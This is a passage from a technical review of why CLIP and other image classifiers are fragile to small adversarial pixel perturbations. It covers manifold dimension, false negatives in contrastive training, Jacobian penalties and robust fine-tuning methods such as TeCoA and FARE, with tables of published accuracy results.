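Salvatore and colleagues then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, most of them from a public leaderboard of robust models and none of them CLIP models. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random noise had to move farther to reach them. The average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones. Some samples from the lowest-dimensional manifolds were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. A set of ImageNet classifiers showed the same trends.

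These results show that the participation ratio doesn't reflect only the starting noise, since the noise was the same for every network. But the ratio may fall just because gradient ascent has to move the noise farther for robust networks. As a made-up example, suppose it moves 3,072-dimensional noise by an average squared distance of 100, in varying amounts along ten shared directions. The participation ratio then drops from 3,072 to about 122. The measured dimension and distance come from the same search, so the method itself produces part of any correlation between them.

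The correlation between robust accuracy and dimension is more informative because robust accuracy is measured with separate attacks. However, low sensitivity could produce this correlation without dimension causing anything, since a less sensitive network would both resist attacks better and require larger changes to the noise. A high measured dimension is also compatible with considerable robustness. One network was 43.21% accurate under attack at 8/255, even though its manifold for frogs had a participation ratio of 3,016 out of 3,072.

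To show that the manifold's dimension causes fragility, researchers would have to reduce the dimension by some means other than making the network less sensitive, and then find that robustness improved. Without such an experiment, saying that the manifold comes close to every image is largely another way of saying that the network is fragile, because it means that a small change can make the network match any image to the concept. The manifold description does add that this happens across the whole space of images, not only around photographs.

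It doesn't distinguish CLIP from supervised classifiers, either. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a participation ratio of more than 130,000 out of the same 150,528 dimensions, compared with CLIP's 135,000. The two figures use different thresholds (a probability of 0.8 for the ResNet-50 and a similarity of 0.6 for CLIP), and both are close to the value for pure noise, so their small difference isn't evidence that CLIP's manifolds are larger.

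## Does contrastive training leave images too close to class boundaries?

Contrastive training without labels probably makes image classifiers somewhat more fragile, at least in the best-controlled experiment, which used CIFAR-10. The proposed explanation is that this training pushes apart images of the same class, spreading each class out and leaving many of its images close to a boundary. But some contrastive networks appear more robust than supervised ones. CLIP's loss compares images with captions rather than with other images, and nobody seems to have tested whether the explanation holds for CLIP.

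### How false negatives could cause fragility

SimCLR trains a network to give two altered copies of an image similar embeddings and to push the embeddings of all other images in the batch away from them. Because it uses no labels, it pushes a picture of a dog away even from other pictures of dogs. Such pairs are called false negatives, and they make up about one in ten negative pairs when a dataset has ten equally common classes, as CIFAR-10 does.

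Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, blame these pairs for making contrastive networks easier to attack. Their argument has three steps:

1. Because of false negatives, training spreads individual images evenly over the sphere.
2. Each class therefore covers a wide region, and the classes are poorly separated.
3. Poor separation leaves images close to a boundary, so a small perturbation can change their label.

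Contrastive training can use labels to avoid false negatives. The supervised contrastive loss pulls all images of a class together and pushes away only images of other classes, so each class can shrink to a tight cluster.

### Does the loss spread images evenly?

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, measure how evenly embeddings cover the sphere with

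log E[exp(−t‖z − z′‖²)]

where z and z′ are the embeddings of two randomly chosen images and t is a positive constant. With t = 2, this is the formula that Ren and colleagues applied to CLIP's prompts. It equals 0 if all embeddings coincide and about −4 if they cover a sphere in 512 dimensions perfectly evenly.

They also proved that, as the number of negatives grows, the contrastive loss (minus a term that doesn't depend on the encoder) approaches

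−(1/τ) E[z·z⁺] + E_z log E_z′ [exp(z·z′/τ)]

Here z⁺ is the embedding of the other copy of the same image. The first term is smallest when both copies have the same embedding. The second is smallest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, if some encoder can achieve this.

The theorem supports the claim that contrastive training favours an even spread, but it describes the best possible encoder, not the one that training finds. No encoder can minimise both terms on a finite dataset, because if all copies of an image share one embedding, 50,000 images give at most 50,000 points, which can't cover the whole sphere.

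SimCLR also applies its loss to the output of a projection head, a small extra network on top of the encoder. The classifier normally uses the encoder's features instead, which may not be evenly spread even if the head's outputs are. CLIP doesn't have this complication, because it classifies images with the same embeddings that its loss compares.

### Does an even spread bring the boundaries close?

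Gupta and colleagues argue that an even spread separates classes poorly. They divide the sphere's surface area by the number of classes and treat the result as the distance from a class centre to its boundary. They then divide the area by the number of images and treat that result as the distance between images of the same class. But in many dimensions, a large difference in area corresponds to a tiny difference in distance. With 50,000 images in ten classes, the two areas differ by a factor of 5,000, but in 128 dimensions the corresponding distances differ by a factor of only about 1.07.

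An even spread of embeddings over the sphere also doesn't determine where each class lies. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under idealised assumptions, two different encoders can both minimise the loss. One maps images with different values of some feature, such as shape, to separate regions of the sphere, while the other ignores that feature. If shape defines the classes, the first encoder separates them completely and the second mixes them.

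Robinson and colleagues found signs of this in practice when they trained 33 SimCLR encoders on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better for recognising colour but worse for shape and texture.

There is a better argument that an even spread brings boundaries close. Suppose two classes fill opposite halves of a unit sphere in 512 dimensions. Almost all of the sphere's surface lies near the equator between them, so half of the images are within 0.03 of the boundary. If each class were a tight cluster at its own pole, its images would be about 1 from the boundary. An even spread can therefore shorten the distance to the boundary about thirtyfold, even when the classes are perfectly separated.

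### Are tight, well-separated classes harder to attack?

Robustness depends on local sensitivity as well as separation, so a network that separates its classes widely can still be easy to fool. Gupta and colleagues, however, say that the link between separation and robustness follows from the definition of adversarial examples.

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept training two supervised convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. At that stage, the classes are almost ideally separated, because the features of each class shrink towards a single point and the class centres move as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the directions from the overall average to any two centres are about 96 degrees apart, so a feature vector would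 have to turn by about 48 degrees to reach the boundary.

PGD at 8/255 could still reduce the accuracy of such networks to 0%. When Su and colleagues aimed the attack at a particular wrong class, the features of the perturbed training images ended up almost exactly at that class's centre. Wide separation therefore doesn't protect a network against perturbations of this size. It could still help against perturbations of a fraction of a grey level, where most of the difference between CLIP and supervised classifiers appears.

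### The same network with three losses

To isolate the effect of the loss, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images). They altered the images in the same way for every loss, except that they used weaker colour changes with cross-entropy, the usual loss for supervised classifiers. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs.

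| Loss | CIFAR-10, unperturbed | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 1/255 | CIFAR-100, unperturbed | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| Self-supervised contrastive (no labels) | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

The self-supervised network was the most fragile on both datasets, and its lower starting accuracy doesn't explain this. On CIFAR-10, it kept 14.8% of its original accuracy, while the cross-entropy network kept 19.5%. But all three networks lost about three-quarters or more of their accuracy under a perturbation of one grey level, so most of their fragility doesn't depend on the choice of loss.

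Class separation on CIFAR-10 fits the argument. In the supervised contrastive network, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance between images of the same class, but in the self-supervised network it was only 1.19 times.

The CIFAR-100 results fit less well, because the supervised contrastive network was less robust than the cross-entropy network, even though the supervised contrastive loss explicitly pulls images of the same class together. We would also need the distance ratios for cross-entropy and for CIFAR-100 to tell whether class separation predicts robustness.

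The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false negatives either, because adding labels to a contrastive loss stops it from pushing images of the same class apart and also makes it pull them together.

*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) also found that networks trained contrastively without labels were the least robust to 20-step PGD attacks on both datasets. Combining the contrastive loss with cross-entropy made the networks more robust even though the contrastive part still pushed images of the same class apart, so labels can help without removing these false negatives.

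### Conflicting results on ImageNet

Gupta and colleagues also attacked publicly available ImageNet models. Of these, SimCLR and MoCo v3 are contrastive. SwAV has no contrastive loss, but it assigns images to clusters of equal size, which also tends to spread them out. BYOL and DINO learn to match the output of a second network and don't push images apart.

| Architecture | Training method | Unperturbed | AutoAttack, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
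|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Supervised | 76.71% | 16.16% | 0.65% |
| ResNet50 | SimCLR | 68.95% | 4.41% | 0.24% |
| ResNet50 | SwAV | 75.34% | 10.81% | 0.20% |
| ResNet50 | BYOL | 74.56% | 17.34% | 1.89% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 81.07% | 46.99% | 27.53% |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3 | 76.66% | 27.88% | 2.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO | 77.99% | 51.46% | 14.14% |

With perturbations of a quarter of a grey level, SimCLR, SwAV and MoCo v3 did worse than the supervised models, while BYOL and DINO did slightly better. We would expect this order if pushing images apart caused fragility. But DINO's advantage depends on the attack and the size of the perturbation. Under PGD at 0.25/255, it scored 57.95%, below the supervised ViT's 59.57%, and at 1/255 it was only about half as accurate.

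Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, disagree with Gupta and colleagues about the role of negatives. They compared seven self-supervised ResNet50s with a supervised one. Under 40 steps of PGD at 0.25/255, accuracy was 42.56% for MoCo v3 (contrastive), 35.39% for the supervised network, 26.79% for SimCLR (also contrastive) and 25.85% for DINO, which doesn't use negatives.

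However, this attack was weak. SimCLR was slightly more accurate under it than under one step of FGSM (24.29%), and Gupta and colleagues' PGD reduced the accuracy of what appears to be the same model to 10.89%.

A PGD attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 was more effective but left the models in the same order: 4.79% for MoCo v3, 1.90% for the supervised network, 0.90% for SimCLR and 0.67% for DINO. Çağatan and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, so MoCo v3's advantage still needs confirming. The architecture also matters, since DINO was more robust than MoCo v3 when both were Vision Transformers.

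Distances between and within classes on CIFAR-10 showed no meaningful correlation with robustness. This is evidence against the claim that separation between classes determines how easily an attack succeeds, though it comes from only eight networks.

Robustness can vary considerably among contrastive methods, even between versions of MoCo. Averaged over many attacks, the first version lost 71% of its accuracy, the second 52% and the third 46%, although all three push images of the same class apart. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the second version's improvement to its nonlinear projection head. The head may help by keeping the even spread out of the features used for classification. If so, CLIP might be more affected, because it has only a linear layer at that point and classifies with that layer's output. But the MoCo versions differ in other ways too, so this explanation is a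 guess.

### Removing the false negatives

Gupta and colleagues then tested their explanation by changing SimCLR's training on CIFAR-10. They excluded a negative if its embedding was too similar to that of the image it was compared with, since the two images probably belonged to the same class. They gradually lowered the similarity threshold from 0.99 to 0.7, because the similarities become more reliable as the network learns.

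The table also includes FNC and IFND, two earlier methods for handling false negatives. FNC uses a fixed threshold and a fixed number of the most similar images, while IFND clusters images and uses the clusters as provisional labels.

| Training method | Unperturbed | FGSM, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.7% | 13.4% | 13.7% | 4.3% |
| SimCLR with FNC | 94.9% | 16.3% | 14.7% | 6.6% |
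| SimCLR with IFND | 95.1% | 18.8% | 15.1% | 7.1% |
| SimCLR with the falling threshold | 93.5% | 24.9% | 19.3% | 8.7% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 31.8% | 24.3% | 11.5% |

Their abstract reports that the method closed up to 68% of the gap between self-supervised and supervised contrastive training. To calculate this, let d be the percentage of its original accuracy that a network loses under attack. The share of the gap closed is

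(d_SimCLR − d_new) / (d_SimCLR − d_supervised)

For FGSM at 16/255, the rounded losses are 86%, 73% and 67%, which gives (86 − 73) / (86 − 67), or 68%. The accuracies in the table give 65% if the losses aren't rounded first.

The headline figure is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because it comes from a single-step attack. The supervised contrastive network was 31.8% accurate under FGSM at 16/255 but only 11.5% accurate under AutoAttack at 2/255, an eighth of the budget. The intervention still helped under AutoAttack. Gupta and colleagues report that it closed 58% of the gap at 1/255 and 72% at 2/255, or 55% and 63% if we again don't round the losses first.

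Cross-entropy is the more relevant comparison for explaining why contrastive networks are more fragile than ordinary classifiers. With the falling threshold, the self-supervised network was 19.3% accurate under AutoAttack at 1/255, slightly above the cross-entropy network's 18.6%. On CIFAR-10, the falling threshold therefore removed the extra fragility, but not the much larger fragility that all these networks share.

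It is less clear that the gain came from removing false negatives. FNC and IFND also target them and improved accuracy on unperturbed images more than the new method did, but they raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 by only 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points. The new method's loss formula counts the excluded images as positives, while the text says the method avoids pulling suspected false negatives together. If it did pull them together, that could explain part of the gain. Measuring the separation between classes after the intervention would show whether it worked as predicted.

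Gupta and colleagues also added the method to RoCL, which trains a contrastive network on perturbed images, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 40.8% to 43.1%. A self-supervised contrastive network that was not trained on perturbed images scored 0.0% at the same perturbation limit. Training on perturbed images can therefore make a contrastive network much more robust even if the training still includes false negatives.

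### Does the argument apply to CLIP?

CLIP's loss compares images only with captions, so it has no term that directly pushes two images apart. A false negative in CLIP's training is a caption that also fits an image it isn't paired with, such as "a dog on a beach" for another photograph of a dog on a beach.

False negatives therefore affect CLIP and SimCLR differently. When two images share a caption, as in the toy example from Chowers and colleagues, nothing in CLIP's loss separates their embeddings, whereas SimCLR would push them apart.

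Images of the same class usually have different captions, though. One dog's caption may mention a sofa and another's a beach, so training pulls the two images towards different texts. CLIP's classes may therefore cover wide regions too, but the cause would be real differences between the images that the captions describe, so removing false negatives wouldn't change that.

Wang and Isola's theorem assumes that both members of a positive pair are the same kind of data and pass through the same encoder, so it doesn't settle whether CLIP's images spread evenly. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) measured the raw outputs of CLIP's ViT-B/32 on photographs and captions from COCO. The images and texts formed two separate ellipsoidal shells, neither centred on the origin. The average image vector was 0.94 times as long as the typical distance between an image and that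 average. This implies an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.47 between two random images, while an even spread over the sphere would give 0.

Levi and Gilboa argue that this arrangement helps CLIP handle false negatives. Captions of common subjects often fit many images, so it's hard to match each image with its own caption. The images of such subjects lie closer to the average image, which limits the penalty for uncertain matches. When Levi and Gilboa moved all the image vectors towards or away from the origin, the loss was lowest close to their original position.

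If this account is right, false negatives in CLIP draw images of common subjects together, whereas Gupta and colleagues argue that they spread images out. Crowding could also leave images close to class boundaries, but Levi and Gilboa did not measure those distances or attack the model.

Images appear to lie close to CLIP's class boundaries. On CIFAR-100, the typical distance was only about 0.01, as estimated earlier from the margins between prompts. But these boundaries depend on text prompts, not on a classifier fitted to the image embeddings. The prompts may divide the space in the wrong place, so an image can be close to a boundary even if its class forms a compact cluster.

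Contrastive training may not be necessary for this kind of fragility. In *Does language help generalization in vision models?*, Devillers, Choksi and colleagues (2021) attacked several networks based on ResNet50 with 100 steps of PGD, using 1,000 ImageNet images. CLIP was less robust than the networks trained only on images, but so was VirTex, which learns by writing captions and has no contrastive loss. However, VirTex was trained on only about 120,000 captioned images, compared with 1.3 million labelled images for the standard ResNet50, so its fragility could have a different cause from CLIP's.

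CLIP can also become more robust without a change in how its loss treats false negatives. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes a version of CLIP trained from the start on adversarial images, still by matching images with captions, and reports that it is much more robust than ordinary CLIP.

No published study seems to have removed false negatives from an image–text model's training and then measured its robustness to small pixel changes. Researchers could train CLIP twice on the same pairs, in one run leaving out negative captions that a separate model judges to fit the image, and compare the smallest perturbations that change each model's labels. To explain any difference, they would also need to measure how far each image's embedding is from the nearest class boundary and how far a label-free attack moves it.

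## Is CLIP fragile because its training never penalises local instability?

CLIP's training never penalises the image encoder for responding strongly to tiny pixel changes, and this probably explains much of its fragility. When researchers fine-tuned CLIP with such a penalty, keeping the text encoder, prompts and architecture the same, its accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rose from 0% to nearly 50%. But ordinary classifiers are also trained without this penalty, so its absence doesn't explain why CLIP appears more fragile than they are.

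### What the loss leaves open

The contrastive loss depends on the image encoder only through the embeddings of the training images. Two encoders that produce the same embeddings for those images have the same loss, no matter how much their embeddings differ for an image one grey level away.

To see how large the difference can be, take any encoder with raw output f(x), and let r(x) be the Euclidean distance from x to the nearest training image. Now define a second encoder

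g(x) = f(x) + k r(x) v

where v is a fixed vector of length 1 and k is any number. At every training image r(x) is zero, so both encoders have the same loss. But a perturbation of length 1.5, the most that a budget of 1/255 allows at CLIP's usual image size, adds up to 1.5k to the raw output. By raising k, we can make the second encoder as sensitive as we like without changing its loss.

This encoder is artificial and, unlike CLIP, would do badly on new photographs, which are far from any training image. But doing well on them requires sensible embeddings only for photographs, and cameras almost never produce the coordinated patterns that an attacker computes. Training on more photographs therefore wouldn't necessarily make the encoder stable.

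The example shows that the loss permits instability, but it doesn't show that training produces it. One likely source is the sensitivity that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved for networks with random weights. If nothing in the loss reduces this sensitivity, much of it may remain after training.

### Does the loss reward sensitivity?

A stronger version of the explanation is that instability helps CLIP match captions. It builds on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019), which argues that adversarial examples arise from non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

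For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is a function h that turns an image into a number. It is useful if

E[y h(x)] > 0

and robustly useful if the same holds after the worst allowed perturbation:

E[min_δ y h(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose that photographs of dogs contain a faint pixel pattern, half a grey level strong, and photographs of cats contain its negative. A network that adds up this pattern over 150,528 pixel values could tell dogs from cats reliably. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to one grey level could turn the dog's pattern into the cat's. If captions mention dogs and cats, CLIP's loss would reward the encoder for responding to the pattern.

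Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by constructing images that contain only such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as changing an image until an ordinary classifier represents it in nearly the same way as a chosen training image. The resulting image looks like noise to a person, but networks trained on these images learned to classify ordinary photographs well.

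Li and colleagues repeated the test with other training methods. They trained encoders on the constructed images, added a linear classifier, and divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio was 0.645 for supervised learning but only 0.074 for contrastive learning with SimCLR. Their summary gives 0.134 as the lowest ratio for any method, so one of these figures must be wrong, but both are far below 0.645. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

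This weakens the case for applying the idea to CLIP, but doesn't refute it. Li and colleagues took the features from supervised networks, and a contrastive network may depend on different features. CLIP also learns from captions, which often name the objects in the picture, so it may resemble a supervised network more than SimCLR does. Nobody seems to have extracted non-robust features from CLIP and tested whether they help to match captions.

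Another of their results supports the weaker version of the explanation. They trained encoders on images containing only robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues had extracted from an adversarially trained network. These encoders were still largely non-robust under AutoAttack. Networks can therefore become unstable even when faint patterns are of little use to them.

The two versions differ on how much a penalty would reduce accuracy on unperturbed images. If sensitivity is merely a leftover, removing it should have little effect on accuracy, but if it carries useful information, accuracy should fall. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, in which case a penalty might suppress both.

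### A theorem about useful but fragile information

Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, proved a version of the stronger claim for a simple model. The label is

y = w_s·s + ρ w_n·n + noise

where s and n are two parts of the input with Gaussian values, w_s and w_n are fixed directions, and ρ sets how much n contributes. Rajput calls n a nuisance because it may stop predicting the label when someone uses the network. An encoder turns the input into an embedding, and a decoder turns the embedding into a prediction. The decoder's output can change by at most L for each unit that the embedding moves.

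The proof has three steps:

1. Ignoring n raises the average squared error by at least ρ², so the best predictor has to use it.
2. The best prediction therefore changes at rate ρ when n moves along w_n (taking w_n to have length 1).
3. The decoder can multiply movement by at most L, so the embedding must move at a rate of at least ρ/L.

If we add random noise of standard deviation σ to the input, the embedding's average squared displacement is at least σ²ρ²/L² to first order, up to a constant that depends on the data.

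The theorem shows how a loss can require sensitivity as well as permit it. But it concerns a linear model with squared error, not a contrastive loss on images and captions. The minimum sensitivity it requires is also small when ρ is small, meaning the pattern is only weakly predictive. Because the theorem sets no upper limit, we can't use it to determine whether a trained network is much more sensitive than its task requires.

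### Penalising average sensitivity

Rajput also trained a small Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 in several ways. One method added Gaussian noise to each image and penalised the squared distance between the clean and noisy embeddings. For small noise, this penalty is approximately σ²‖J‖_F², so minimising it lowers average sensitivity.

The table shows the size of the Jacobian, ‖J‖_F, and the spread of the classes. Spread is the average distance between images of the same class divided by the average distance between class centres, so a lower value means tighter classes.

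| Training | Size of the Jacobian | Spread of the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.58 | 1.093 |
| With noisy copies, no penalty | 13.09 | 1.074 |
| With noisy copies and the penalty | 8.08 | 0.904 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 2.99 | 1.353 |

Using noisy copies without a penalty achieved about four-fifths of the full method's reduction in sensitivity. Adversarial training reduced sensitivity most but left the classes most spread out. A change in training can therefore make an encoder more stable while moving its images closer to the boundaries, so we have to check both effects in CLIP. The experiment measured the average response and the layout of the classes, not accuracy under attack, and it did not use a CLIP model.

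A low average response doesn't guarantee a low worst-case response, because an attacker can move an embedding much farther than random noise does. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) derives a penalty better suited to per-pixel attacks. The penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, similar to the first-order condition for a label to flip. Adding it to the ordinary loss gives an approximate upper bound on the loss under attack.

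*DREG* (2026) credits Hoffman and colleagues with showing that penalising the Jacobian with respect to the input makes networks more robust. This supports the missing-penalty explanation for neural networks in general, but no one seems to have tested the penalty on CLIP in a way that isolates its effect. A Jacobian penalty also controls the slope only at the training image. The slope may be steeper elsewhere in the box of allowed perturbations, which adversarial training searches.

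### TeCoA and FARE

Most attempts to make CLIP robust use adversarial fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2022. It keeps the text encoder fixed and searches for the perturbation of each ImageNet image that most increases the classification loss, then trains the image encoder to match the perturbed image to the prompt for its correct class.

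FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses neither labels nor text. It minimises

max_z ‖φ(z) − φ_original(x)‖²

averaged over the training images x. Here φ is the raw output of the encoder being trained, φ_original is that of the original encoder, which stays frozen, and z ranges over all images within the perturbation budget of x. In practice, ten steps of PGD search for the worst z, and training then pulls its output back towards the original output for the clean image.

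Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 with both methods for two passes through ImageNet. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They tested with the first two attacks in AutoAttack, using 100 steps each and a targeted version of the scale-independent loss. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on 13 other datasets.

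| Encoder | Budget in training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

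TeCoA did best on ImageNet, partly because it trains on ImageNet's labels. With a training budget of 2/255, it raised clean accuracy there by more than five points, so it must have changed the margins as well as the encoder's sensitivity. On other datasets, it lost more clean accuracy than FARE. On Stanford Cars, for instance, clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA and to 70.5% with FARE.

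### Why FARE is the more informative experiment

FARE changes almost none of the factors behind the other explanations. The text encoder and prompts stay the same, so the distances between prompts do too. CLIP still compares embeddings by cosine similarity, and the images have the same number of pixels. The image encoder keeps its architecture and starts from contrastively trained weights.

The loss also ties the clean embeddings to their old positions. Suppose that the largest distance in FARE's loss is D for some image x. The unperturbed image is itself one of the allowed choices of z, so

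‖φ(x) − φ_original(x)‖ ≤ D

Every perturbed output is also within D of the same point, which means that

‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖ ≤ 2D

If training makes D small, the clean output stays close to where it was before training, and an attacker can move it only slightly from where it is afterwards. Embedding displacement should then fall, with little change in the margins or the modality gap.

In practice D isn't zero, so we need to check how far the clean embeddings moved. On ImageNet, whose training images FARE used, clean accuracy fell by only 0.7 points with the smaller budget. LLaVA also still worked with the new encoder, without any retraining of its language model. Its caption score on COCO fell from 115.5 to 109.9 with FARE and to 98.4 with TeCoA, both fine-tuned at 2/255. FARE therefore seems to have preserved the encoder's outputs fairly well on everyday photographs.

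The fine-tuned model did less well on unfamiliar images. On EuroSAT's satellite pictures, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4%, so many of those embeddings must have moved across class boundaries. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found another sign of movement in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They compared CLIP's answers with people's on which of two pictures was more similar to a third. The original ViT-L/14 agreed with people 81.7% of the time and the version fine-tuned with FARE at 4/255 agreed 87.2% of the time, so the fine-tuning must have changed at least one answer in 20.

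If larger margins alone explain FARE's gain on ImageNet, the typical image must be roughly nine times as far from its nearest boundary as before, assuming the original ViT-L/14 is similar to ViT-B/16. The encoder fine-tuned with the smaller budget kept 62% of its correct answers at 2/255, so a typical correctly classified image withstood a change of two grey levels. DeepFool needed a median of only 0.23 grey levels to change the label of the original ViT-B/16.

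This would take only a small shift, less than 0.1 if images start about 0.01 from the boundary, as the margins on CIFAR-100 suggested. But most images would have to shift away from their own nearest boundary, and FARE has no labels or prompts from which to learn where the boundaries are. Lower sensitivity is the more plausible explanation, and it also fits the lower drift ratios of fine-tuned encoders. Fine-tuning alone isn't enough, since Xing and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on unperturbed images made it almost no more robust.

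A direct test would measure the similarity margins, the modality gap and the displacement under a label-free attack on the same images, before and after FARE. No one seems to have published such a set of measurements.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) extended FARE to larger encoders from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. They fine-tuned each encoder with a budget of 2/255 and tested it on ImageNet at the same budget, using the same two attacks as before.

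| Image encoder | Clean, original | Clean, FARE | 2/255, original | 2/255, FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 74.7% | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 77.2% | 76.8% | 0.0% | 48.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 77.8% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 41.8% |

The improvement therefore extends beyond OpenAI's model. ViT-g/14 did worse than the smaller ViT-H/14, possibly because the researchers trained it with smaller batches. ViT-H/14 lost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy, which suggests that most of its original sensitivity wasn't necessary for recognising ImageNet's classes.

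Other encoders lost much more clean accuracy when they were made robust. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports 67.41% accuracy on clean ImageNet images for the original CLIP, which suggests that it tested one of the smaller encoders. FARE lowered this to 54.90% and raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 1/255 from 3.78% to 25.97%. On 15 other datasets, average clean accuracy fell from 62.54% to 58.29%, while robust accuracy rose from 7.85% to 30.86%. The argument that clean embeddings stay near their old positions is much weaker here, at least for ImageNet.

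These results don't settle whether non-robust features help CLIP. The small drop in clean accuracy for ViT-H/14 suggests they contribute little on ImageNet, while the larger drops elsewhere are what we would expect if they mattered. But clean accuracy could also fall because a small encoder can't satisfy both demands at once, or because fine-tuning on one dataset distorts the embeddings of others.

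The penalty changes which patterns the encoder responds to. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and altered its pixels until its embedding resembled that of a photograph. This produced only noise with the original CLIP, but recognisable versions of the photograph's content with an encoder fine-tuned by FARE.

The choice of training images and budgets also matters, because a penalty on one set of images doesn't make an encoder stable on all others. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) used ten steps of PGD at 4/255 to test encoders fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, FARE was 0.16% accurate after fine-tuning at 1/255 and 0.83% after fine-tuning at 4/255. TeCoA reached 1.65% and 3.07% at the same two fine-tuning budgets. By contrast, Schlarmann and colleagues' ViT-L/14, fine-tuned with FARE on ImageNet at 4/255, was 33.3% accurate under attack at that budget.

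### Using CLIP's own loss on attacked images

FARE's success doesn't prove that the contrastive loss is at fault, although FARE replaces that loss during fine-tuning. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the loss and changed the images. Their method, AdvFLYP, takes a million image–text pairs from the web and perturbs all the images in a batch together to maximise the contrastive loss. It then trains the image encoder to match the perturbed images with their captions.

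AdvFLYP reportedly outperformed earlier methods of adversarial fine-tuning on 14 datasets. If so, a contrastive loss can train a fairly robust encoder even if false negatives stay in the training data, as long as it is also applied to nearby perturbed images. The problem would then lie less in the form of the loss than in the images used to compute it.

The full version of AdvFLYP adds one penalty to keep the caption probabilities stable and another to keep the embeddings stable. The researchers found that the first mainly improved robustness and the second mainly improved clean accuracy. Unstable embeddings could still cause the fragility, because the main loss already discourages harmful movement, so an extra penalty on all movement may add little protection.

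Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) combine TeCoA and FARE in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*. They point out that TeCoA performs poorly on new classes, while FARE transfers better but is less accurate on the classes used in training. They train one encoder with each method, push the two towards similar outputs on clean images, and average their weights. They report better results than with either method alone.

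*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) gives more weight to attacked images on which the model is unsure of the right class. It also penalises the distance between the original and fine-tuned encoders' outputs for the same attacked image. Measuring local instability would require comparing one encoder's outputs for two nearby images, so this second term doesn't measure it. Gains from such combined methods are therefore weaker evidence than FARE's gains that CLIP is fragile because its training never penalises local instability.

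### Adversarial training from the start

Fine-tuning can only repair an encoder that ordinary training has already shaped. *Double Visual Defense* instead trains a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the beginning. The paper first trains the text encoder on clean data and freezes it, then trains the image encoder to match images perturbed with up to four steps of PGD per image to the right captions.

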